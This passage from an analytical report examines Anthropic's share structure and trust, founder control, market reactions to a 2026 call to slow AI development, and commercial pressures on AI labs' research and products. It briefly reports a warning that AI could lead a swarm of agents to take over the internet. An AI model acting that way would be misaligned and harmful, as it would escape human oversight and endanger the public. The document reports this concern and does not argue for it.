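When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the trust had four members and one vacancy. Lichtenberg lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its membership supports that view, since all four have run or advised important institutions but none is known for AI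 research. Christiano, a well-known AI researcher, was an original trustee and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The founders' voting majority is much newer. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The prospectus describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
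|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

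The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other shareholder matters. The founders vote their Class F share as a group, so any four of the seven control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't in the group.

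The founders can also vote their ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million, for a total of 1.68 billion. Amazon, Google and the company's charitable fund hold about a third of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion shares, and those shares carry no votes. The founders therefore have roughly 14% of the Class A shares and, with their Class F shares, about 57% of the general vote.

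If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. A falling-out among the founders could therefore let ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The trust would still elect most of the board, but ordinary shareholders would control the general vote, which fills three board seats and approves any merger.

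### Who can overrule the trust

The founders can't outvote the trust on its four directors, because the general vote doesn't cover those seats. The trust could also normally block a charter amendment that would take away its powers. Under Delaware law, an amendment normally needs a proposal from the board, and the trust elects most of the board. It then needs a majority of shareholders' votes. A class of shares also gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

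loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found similar protection in the charter that was in force shortly before the listing. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and large majorities of several other classes did too.

However, Anthropic deliberately created another route. In its 2023 description of the trust, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It justified this by calling the trust an experiment that might need correcting. It also said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but didn't give the percentages. loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026.

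Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, reports that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The employees' part in this probably comes from their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described before the filing as carrying tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. On this reading, the founders can't remove the trust's powers without employees' support. Where the general vote decides, outside investors can't remove those powers without the founders, because the investors hold less than half of that vote.

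At OpenAI, employees who sided with their dismissed chief executive defeated the board through an improvised revolt, in which they threatened to join Microsoft. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of Anthropic's employees sided with him, they and the founders could use their votes instead, through a legal procedure. That could save the company from reckless trustees, but it also means the trust is weakest when the founders and staff are united, which is quite likely in a dispute about whether a model they have spent a year building is too dangerous to sell.

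The trust could also lose influence by being slow to fill a board seat. While one of the trust's four seats was vacant, the board had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Under the charter examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. So until the trust filled the seat, Amodei's side could win a vote that the trust was supposed to be able to decide.

### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

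Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide what to release. The trust doesn't approve models, and the prospectus explicitly denies it any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus doesn't seem to require management to leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

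The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy gave the chief executive and a designated safety official the final decision on releases, and required them to inform the board and the trust. Anthropic made Kaplan the safety official. He and the chief executive are also two of the seven people who now control the general vote.

To stop a release, Anthropic's trust would have to persuade its directors to intervene or replace them with people who would. That could take weeks, and a launch might be days away. The trust gets advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has more power over a single release, because it can order a halt directly. Anthropic's trust is more independent of the business, since its members have no financial stake and don't sit on the company's board.

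Outsiders have little legal recourse. Delaware allows only shareholders to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance competing interests properly. In a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a model could sue for damages, but they couldn't use this rule to challenge the decision to release it. Attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it, but no charity controls Anthropic.

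### Founder control at Meta, SpaceX and Google

Founders control several of Anthropic's rivals without such a trust. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes before it absorbed xAI. Each can outvote all other shareholders, including in board elections. At Anthropic, four founders have to agree, and even then they fill only three of the seven board seats.

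Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet and has no independent board with power over it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Like OpenAI, DeepMind failed to secure independence from its funder, but DeepMind was trying to regain control it had already sold.

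Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so investors can't overrule him, but they can still put pressure on him. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds, partly because shareholders disliked its spending on virtual reality, which lost $13.7 billion that year. Zuckerberg kept funding virtual reality, but he also cut 11,000 jobs that November and promised a more efficient company. A low share price hurts even a founder who can't be outvoted, because it reduces his wealth and makes it harder to pay employees in shares.

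### Whether founder control protects safety

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their majority in the general vote could protect a costly safety decision. If Anthropic held back a model and its shares fell by 40%, other shareholders couldn't install three new directors or approve a sale to a less cautious buyer. A merger would need approval from both the board, where the trust elects the majority, and the general vote, which the founders control.

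However, investors had little formal power to begin with. In 2023, Anthropic gave its newer investors the right to elect one director so that the board would hear their views directly. Yasmin Razavi held that seat before the listing. The general vote now fills all three seats that the trust doesn't, so the founders have gained control of the one that investors used to choose. The listing opened the company to millions of potential new shareholders who might have pushed for quick profits, and the founders' share was a defence against them. But it also gave the founders more power over investors than they'd had when the company was private.

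The founders also have a financial interest. At the listing price of $83, each one's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) puts Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, which is tiny in comparison. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%. Founders who gave away that much would have less reason to chase profits, but they would also lose less if a bad decision ruined the company.

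The founders' votes protect them from shareholders, but not from the other pressures on Anthropic. The company must still pay its suppliers, and a rival can still release a better model. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, even though Amodei called in September for the whole industry to do so. If the founders already feel unable to slow down alone, protection from shareholders may not change much.

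Founder control is therefore a safeguard only as long as at least four of these seven people want to be careful. The same majority would protect them if they became less cautious, and the trust would then have to act against them. The strongest test of Anthropic's structure would be whether the trust's directors could stop the release of a model that the founders, most of the staff and the largest investors all wanted to release.

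## What stock and bond prices reveal about investors' interests

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sell their shares. The price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so a sudden price change after news gives a rough measure of how much shareholders stand to gain or lose from it.

### How an event study works

Most shares rise and fall with the market as a whole. An event study tries to remove that common movement to see what a particular piece of news did. It calculates an abnormal return:

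abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from the share's past returns, often using about a year of daily prices. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how much the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market. Suppose a share with α = 0 and β = 1.5 falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. The share would normally fall 1.5%, so its abnormal return is −2.5%.

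Researchers then compare the abnormal return with how much the share price usually moves. An abnormal return of −2.5% would stand out for an electricity company but not for a volatile chip maker.

An event study works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time. If investors thought the bad news was 40% likely, the price will already have fallen by about 40% of the total drop, and the study measures only the rest.

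### The September 2026 slowdown call

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Progress would "still seem fast", he wrote (Amodei, 2026). His plan had three parts: independent monitoring of models during development, industry-wide regulation and global regulation (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*).

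The leaders of the main rival labs endorsed the essay the same day. It appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

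The idea wasn't entirely new to investors. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The September call went further and came from the people who run the companies.

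President Trump rejected it. He said he worried about losing America's lead over China, and on Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

### How shares moved on 14 September

Markets were closed when the essay appeared, so investors could first trade on it on Monday 14 September. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.5% that day to 7,619.98, although more of its stocks rose than fell, according to the Associated Press report *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell 0.6%.

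Chip shares did much worse. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chip companies, lost 5.86%, as 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*. All 30 fell, and it was the index's worst day since 1 July, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026). The table applies the formula to some of the closing prices, using the S&P 500 as the market. It assumes that α is 0 and β is 1.5 for every share, whereas a proper study would estimate both for each one.

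| Share or index | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | −5.1% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.6% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −3.7% |
| Intel | −5.6% | −4.9% |
| Marvell | −7.3% | −6.6% |
| Adobe (software) | +5.3% | +6.0% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +13.9% | +14.6% |

The choice of β hardly matters here because the market moved so little. Even with a β of 2.5, the chip index's abnormal return would be −4.7%. Nvidia lost $176.6 billion of market value that day, according to 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026), and its abnormal return of −2.6% accounts for about $139 billion of that loss.

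It is harder to say how unusual this was. A move this large would happen by chance on about one day in 25 if the chip index's abnormal return had a standard deviation of 2.5% in 2026, and on about one day in 12 if the standard deviation was 3%. Chip shares were volatile that year, so the higher figure is plausible.

Cloud companies held up better. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Monday morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. By the close, communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, was up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

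Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg by saying that if AI progress slowed, cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had, while chip makers would lose orders. Amazon, for example, had a $42.4 billion shortfall in the year to September. If it had halved its purchases and kept the same operating cash flow, it would have had a surplus of about $63 billion.

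So a slowdown could benefit some of the companies that pay for AI. The price moves fit the earlier argument that chip makers and cloud owners want different rules, although they come from a single day. They also suggest that chip makers' shareholders have a stronger financial reason than Alphabet's shareholders to oppose a rule that limits training.

### Other explanations for the fall

Investors received plenty of other bad news that Monday. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel in the morning. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders thought the Federal Reserve would probably raise rates that Wednesday. The Chinese financial news outlet 金融界 (Jinrongjie) also cites bad news from Bank of America.

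Expensive oil and higher interest rates poorly explain why chip shares in particular fell. Both hurt most companies, yet most shares in the S&P 500 rose. Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, but that should have hurt software companies too, and many of them rose.

OpenAI's listing plans are a more serious rival explanation. In an interview released the same Saturday, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo on Monday. SoftBank's shareholders may have feared slower AI development, but they had also just learned that the company would wait longer for a chance to sell its OpenAI stake. The delay could also have hurt chip makers, since OpenAI would have less money for chips. An event study can't separate the effects of two announcements that reached the market at the same time.

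Chip shares were also already falling. Nvidia lost 8.3% between 4 and 14 September, dropping about 5% before the call and another 3.4% after it. Part of Monday's fall may have continued a slide that began for other reasons, though worries about AI safety had also been growing during that slide, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

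Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors could have been reacting to different parts of it. Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. That warning would explain the jump in cybersecurity shares better than slower model development would. The rise in software shares fits a slowdown, since fears of competition from AI had hurt these companies. Erik Kratz, an investment manager quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), thought the real danger was "regulatory overreaction".

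The size of the fall also can't show how likely investors thought a slowdown was. An abnormal return of −5.1% means they raised the probability by 17 percentage points if a real slowdown would cut chip makers' value by 30%, but by 51 points if it would cut their value by only 10%.

Critics of the call suspected self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". If investors had agreed that new rules would protect the leading labs, the owners of those labs should have gained. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September. SoftBank's shares fell, which is slight evidence that investors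 did not expect the rules to protect the labs. Alphabet's shares rose, which is consistent with investors expecting that protection, but also with Luria's explanation.

Share prices can't show what owners want, because a sale lowers the price by the same amount whatever the seller's motive. A fund manager who sold Nvidia on Monday morning might have opposed a slowdown because it would cost her clients money. Or she might have been frightened by the essay, hoped governments would act on it, and sold because she thought they would.

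### What happened after the call

The losses were brief. 樊 reports that the chip index rose 3.14% on 17 September. The next day the S&P 500 closed at 7,650.50 (APA, *US-Börsen mehrheitlich wenig bewegt*, 2026), less than 0.1% below its level before the essay. The Nasdaq composite reached a record on 22 September. By 25 September it was 2.8% higher than before the call, based on the closing level in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026).

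Holloway (2026) reports in *The Weekly Close* that chip and AI shares surged that week and that chip suppliers rose again the week after. AI shares then dropped sharply, and the Nasdaq 100 lost 5.64% in the week to 16 October, according to Holloway. By then, too much else had happened to attribute market moves to an essay from a month earlier.

Investors may have concluded that no slowdown was coming. Luria noted on 14 September that no lab had announced a halt to training, and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Less than two weeks later, Anthropic signed its $11.6 billion cloud deal with Akamai, which also gave it the right to buy up to 5% of Akamai. One portfolio manager saw the deal as a sign that "people are still investing". Investors may instead have decided that a slowdown would do little damage. Kratz argued that a credible safety framework would make long-term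 spending on data centres easier to justify.

The proposals have become more detailed since. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
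- outsiders test and audit them
- evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a speed limit keeps AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself
- the government can pace the frontier as a whole

By early December 2026, Congress had not made any of this law. Independent evaluators could make a lab's conduct easier to check, but they don't slow the lab down by themselves. Amodei also limited how much American companies should slow down, writing in the first essay that democracies could do so only as much as their lead over China allowed.

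Amodei renewed the proposals the same month Anthropic listed its shares, so the September fall evidently didn't lead him to drop them. This doesn't show whether concern about the share price affected anything Anthropic did, such as how fast it trained its next model.

### DeepSeek and other market shocks

Nvidia's shares had a larger fall on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, its cheaply trained reasoning model. They fell 17%, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% that day, so with the same assumed β of 1.5, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −15%, nearly six times as large as on 14 September 2026.

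The timing of the fall is odd for an event study, because DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, on 20 January, and had published the model it was built on in December. If investors had understood the news at once, prices should have moved then. The main change over the weekend before the fall was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, and Reuters describes the episode as a short-lived hiccup.

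DeepSeek and the slowdown call both raised the possibility that AI would need fewer chips, the first because AI had become cheaper to build and the second because developers would hold back. Nvidia's shareholders lost money both times, although the two prospects are very different for safety, and cheap copying might make AI harder to control. The shareholders' financial interest is in AI development that is both fast and expensive, which is narrower than an interest in AI succeeding.

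Safety incidents are harder to study this way. In February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a telescope in an advertisement. Investors may have been less worried about the carelessness than about competition from Microsoft, which had unveiled its own AI search engine the day before. Customers could also see the mistake, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a hidden danger.

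Investors usually learn a bill's outcome gradually, because its chances change with every committee vote and amendment. By the time a governor signs it, they may already fully expect it to become law. Researchers can add up the abnormal returns on all the important dates, but if they choose the dates after looking at the prices, they can find almost any result.

A better design compares many companies instead of one or two. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang ranked listed American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the highest-ranked companies outperformed those in the lowest-ranked by about 0.4% a day. A study of a safety law could likewise compare companies the law would cover with similar ones just outside its limits. This is difficult for frontier AI because so few developers are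 listed.

### What bond yields can show

Bond prices reflect expectations about the whole economy. A bond's yield is the annual return its buyer gets from holding it to the end, and a real yield subtracts expected inflation. A standard economic model links the real yield to what people expect of the future:

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real yield, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher yield.

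Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real yield is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the yield rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but they see a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the yield rises to 8%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first circulated in 2023. They found that real interest rates and growth expectations tend to rise together across countries, as the model predicts. Long-term real yields were low at the time, so they concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy, or destroy humanity, soon.

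*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in US bond yields instead of their level, using an event study of major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, that means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

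This result is surprising if new models were making investors more excited about AI. Perhaps the releases disappointed them. Investors may also have found the models reassuring, since a lower chance of extinction reduces yields just as lower growth does. The sample is also small, covering only two years of major releases, so a few that happened to coincide with inflation news could greatly affect the result.

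The ten-year US yield rose from 3.97% in February 2026, before the war with Iran, to nearly 5.2% on 25 September. Choe attributes the rise to inflation, government debt and other worries. Because these yields also include expected inflation, the rise should not be read as a sudden belief in transformative AI. On the Monday after the call for a slowdown, the ten-year yield closed at 4.98%, barely above Friday's 4.96%. A credible slowdown should have lowered it by reducing both expected growth and the risk of disaster, but rising oil prices were pushing it up.

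Bond yields are even weaker evidence than share prices of investors' interests in particular rules, because they combine the expectations of everyone who saves or borrows, including people who have never thought about AI. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe also has no simple way to profit from it, since nobody would be left to pay out on the bet.

### Anthropic's share price

Until November 2026, investors could invest in Anthropic only through private sales or through companies that owned part of it. A funding round announced in the spring valued it at $965 billion. Its bankers first offered shares to the public at $70 to $78, then set the price at $83. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, 55% more than in the spring. But Pejic says investors had expected $2 trillion.

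Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic itself sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares, and would have raised about $13.5 billion more by selling them at the closing price. Companies often accept such a loss because a low offer price makes it easier to sell a huge number of shares at once.

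The shares then fell to about $82, slightly below the offer price, before climbing past $110 on 1 December. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so that rise added about $500 billion to its valuation in a week, nearly 30 times its third-quarter revenue. Pejic attributes the rise to Anthropic's addition to a major share index, which obliges funds that follow the index to buy the shares, and to news that its models might have broken some encryption.

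Researchers can't yet learn much about such moves from an event study, because there are hardly any past prices from which to estimate Anthropic's β, and the two events overlapped. But if the encryption news did raise the price, investors were rewarding the kind of capability that safety rules are meant to control. They may have taken that capability as a sign that the model was powerful and would sell well for other uses.

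### OpenAI's valuation problem

OpenAI also has a high valuation to justify. Early in 2026 it was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Pejic puts its latest target for a private valuation, already reduced, at $1.25 trillion and thinks the company would be valued at far less on the stock market.

OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had $17 billion. As a rough estimate, if investors paid as much for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue as they paid for Anthropic's at $83 a share, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion. With Anthropic at $110 a share, OpenAI would be worth about $1.17 trillion. Both estimates are below $1.25 trillion, and Pejic expects a further discount because OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's.

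A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous round. The company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. To raise $80 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 6.4% of itself at a valuation of $1.25 trillion but 9.1% at $880 billion. Employees would also learn that their shares had lost value, and suppliers and lenders could become more cautious.

A high valuation puts pressure on a private company to grow quickly, because otherwise it may face a down round, in which it sells shares at a lower price than before. Suppose OpenAI held back a model for six months and its revenue stayed flat. Investors who had paid for fast growth would want a lower price at the next round, just when the company needed their money. A company that had raised money at a lower valuation could delay a model with less risk of a down round.

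Altman said OpenAI was staying private because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better without a listing. In June, when it filed its confidential listing papers, OpenAI had already said that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company". A low valuation would also be a reason to wait. If OpenAI listed as soon as AI shares recovered, with the safety work unfinished, that would suggest it had been waiting for a better price.

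### Whether a listing makes slowing down costlier

Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that once the labs are listed, shareholders will be "demanding of them to continue to grow". There is good evidence that managers of listed companies respond to such demands. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, mostly at listed companies. Around 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half would delay a new project. Safety testing is vulnerable to such cuts because its benefits rarely appear in the next quarter's results.

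Pressure from impatient shareholders could also slow the building of data centres. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares listed American companies with similar private ones and finds that the listed companies invested substantially less, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Shareholders might therefore push a developer to release models early while spending less on the next generation.

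A lower share price costs a company less than it may seem. Suppose Anthropic has 18 billion shares and wants to raise $20 billion. At $100 a share, it has to issue 200 million new shares, or about 1.1% of the company. If a safety delay cuts the price to $70, it has to issue 286 million, or about 1.6%, so existing shareholders give up an extra half a percent of the company. Going public also made a slowdown more affordable in one respect, because the listing left Anthropic with enough cash that it doesn't need to sell shares soon.

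A lower share price affects employees more directly. Someone with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose $600,000 in the same fall, and could see the loss during a meeting about whether to delay the model. Before the listing, the value of those shares changed only when the company raised money or arranged a share sale. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much employees with valuable shares can influence a company.

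A stock market listing probably makes the cost of caution more visible and immediate, particularly for staff. But staying private may be no easier for a developer short of money, since a few large investors can refuse to fund the next round.

### Shareholder resolutions on AI

Shareholders can say more directly what they want by proposing a resolution for a vote at a company's annual meeting. In the United States these resolutions are usually advisory, so the board may ignore one that passes. Several early resolutions concerned AI.

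| Company and date | What the resolution asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee to oversee AI | About 10% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 43% |

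All four shareholder proposals failed. Those at Apple and Netflix won high support for proposals that management opposed, but they asked only for information. The AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, was behind both, and much of its concern was about jobs and workers' rights. A vote for a report on AI ethics is weak evidence that a shareholder would accept lower profits to delay a dangerous model.

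These votes give mixed support to the theory that owners of the whole market should favour caution. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British fund manager Legal & General, which both hold shares in thousands of companies, backed the Apple resolution. But Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, reported supporting none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the year to June 2024.

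Founder control makes some shareholder votes hard to interpret. At Meta, where Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, a resolution he opposes can't get more than about 40% even if every other shareholder supports it. At Anthropic, where the founders have about 57% of the general vote, the limit for a resolution they oppose would be about 43%. A result of 30% there would mean that most outside shareholders supported the resolution, assuming they all voted.

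## Research output and product choices as evidence of commercial pressure

If money changes what AI companies build, the research they publish and the products they sell should show some trace of it. Both are public, unlike most contracts and board minutes, but they are hard to interpret because researchers would often have made the profitable choice anyway.

### Who does the research

Companies had taken over much of leading AI research before the recent surge in spending. According to MIT Sloan, Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed reported in 2023 that companies' models were on average 29 times larger than universities', and that companies built 96% of the largest models. Companies also had the top model on standard tests 91% of the time, sometimes in partnership with universities. *Who is leading in AI?*, a 2023 comparison of company research, credits Google, OpenAI and Meta with a large fraction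 of the technical ideas behind today's language models.

Ahmed said many researchers had given up lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with industry, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. Money can therefore change what people study without any company asking them to. Counts of who did the research can't show how large this effect is, because they don't measure what researchers would otherwise have studied.

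### Which safety questions companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined the content of generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 generative AI papers of all kinds and the universities produced 3,578.

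The study reports a full sample of 9,439 papers, but its totals for companies and universities add up to 8,261. The difference of 1,178 equals the number of safety papers, so the larger figure probably counts them twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between companies and universities.

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a list of risks that arise once people are using AI. The table converts some of their counts into rates.

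| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at roughly a third the rate. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, since customers pay for accurate answers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. The medical gap may have a simpler explanation, since universities often have hospitals and medical researchers nearby.

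Commercial pressure alone doesn't explain the figures for behaviour. Companies and universities studied it about equally rarely, and no paper from either group covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. Universities had no chatbot business to protect, but they had little access to records of real conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers that access.

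Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%). Much of this work was on testing models before release and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Theories of liability and customer demand suggest that companies should neglect rare disasters and fix everyday faults, but Strauss and colleagues criticise the companies for nearly the opposite. This may be partly because the same alignment methods can make a model both safer and more useful to customers. Strauss and colleagues also point to many researchers' belief in existential risk, which they held before their companies had much to sell.

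Publications are an incomplete record of what companies study. The sample leaves out system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks, and it can't include research that companies keep private. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but its staff were also moving from pure research to work on Google's Gemini models.

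### The turn to coding agents

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became one of the industry's main products in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic had a strong financial reason to build them. Usage fees brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, or 83% of its revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). If a chatbot's answer uses 2,000 tokens and an agent repairing a program uses 2 million, then at $10 per million tokens the answer brings in two cents and the repair $20.

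In February 2026, Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers.

Developers also have good technical reasons to start with code. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, which makes it easier to train and test a model. Developers can also use coding agents in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025, though research may not have sped up by as much.

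The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no venture capitalists to satisfy, because a hedge fund run by its founder paid for its early work. Its first public release, in November 2023, was still a coding model. AI developers would therefore probably have turned to coding without pressure from investors, though investors may have made the shift faster and larger.

### Advertising, flattery and companionship

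Advertising is better evidence of commercial pressure because it doesn't make a model more capable. In 2024, Altman called it a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026, the company said it would test ads in ChatGPT for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. It said the ads wouldn't influence answers and would help more people use the service with fewer limits.

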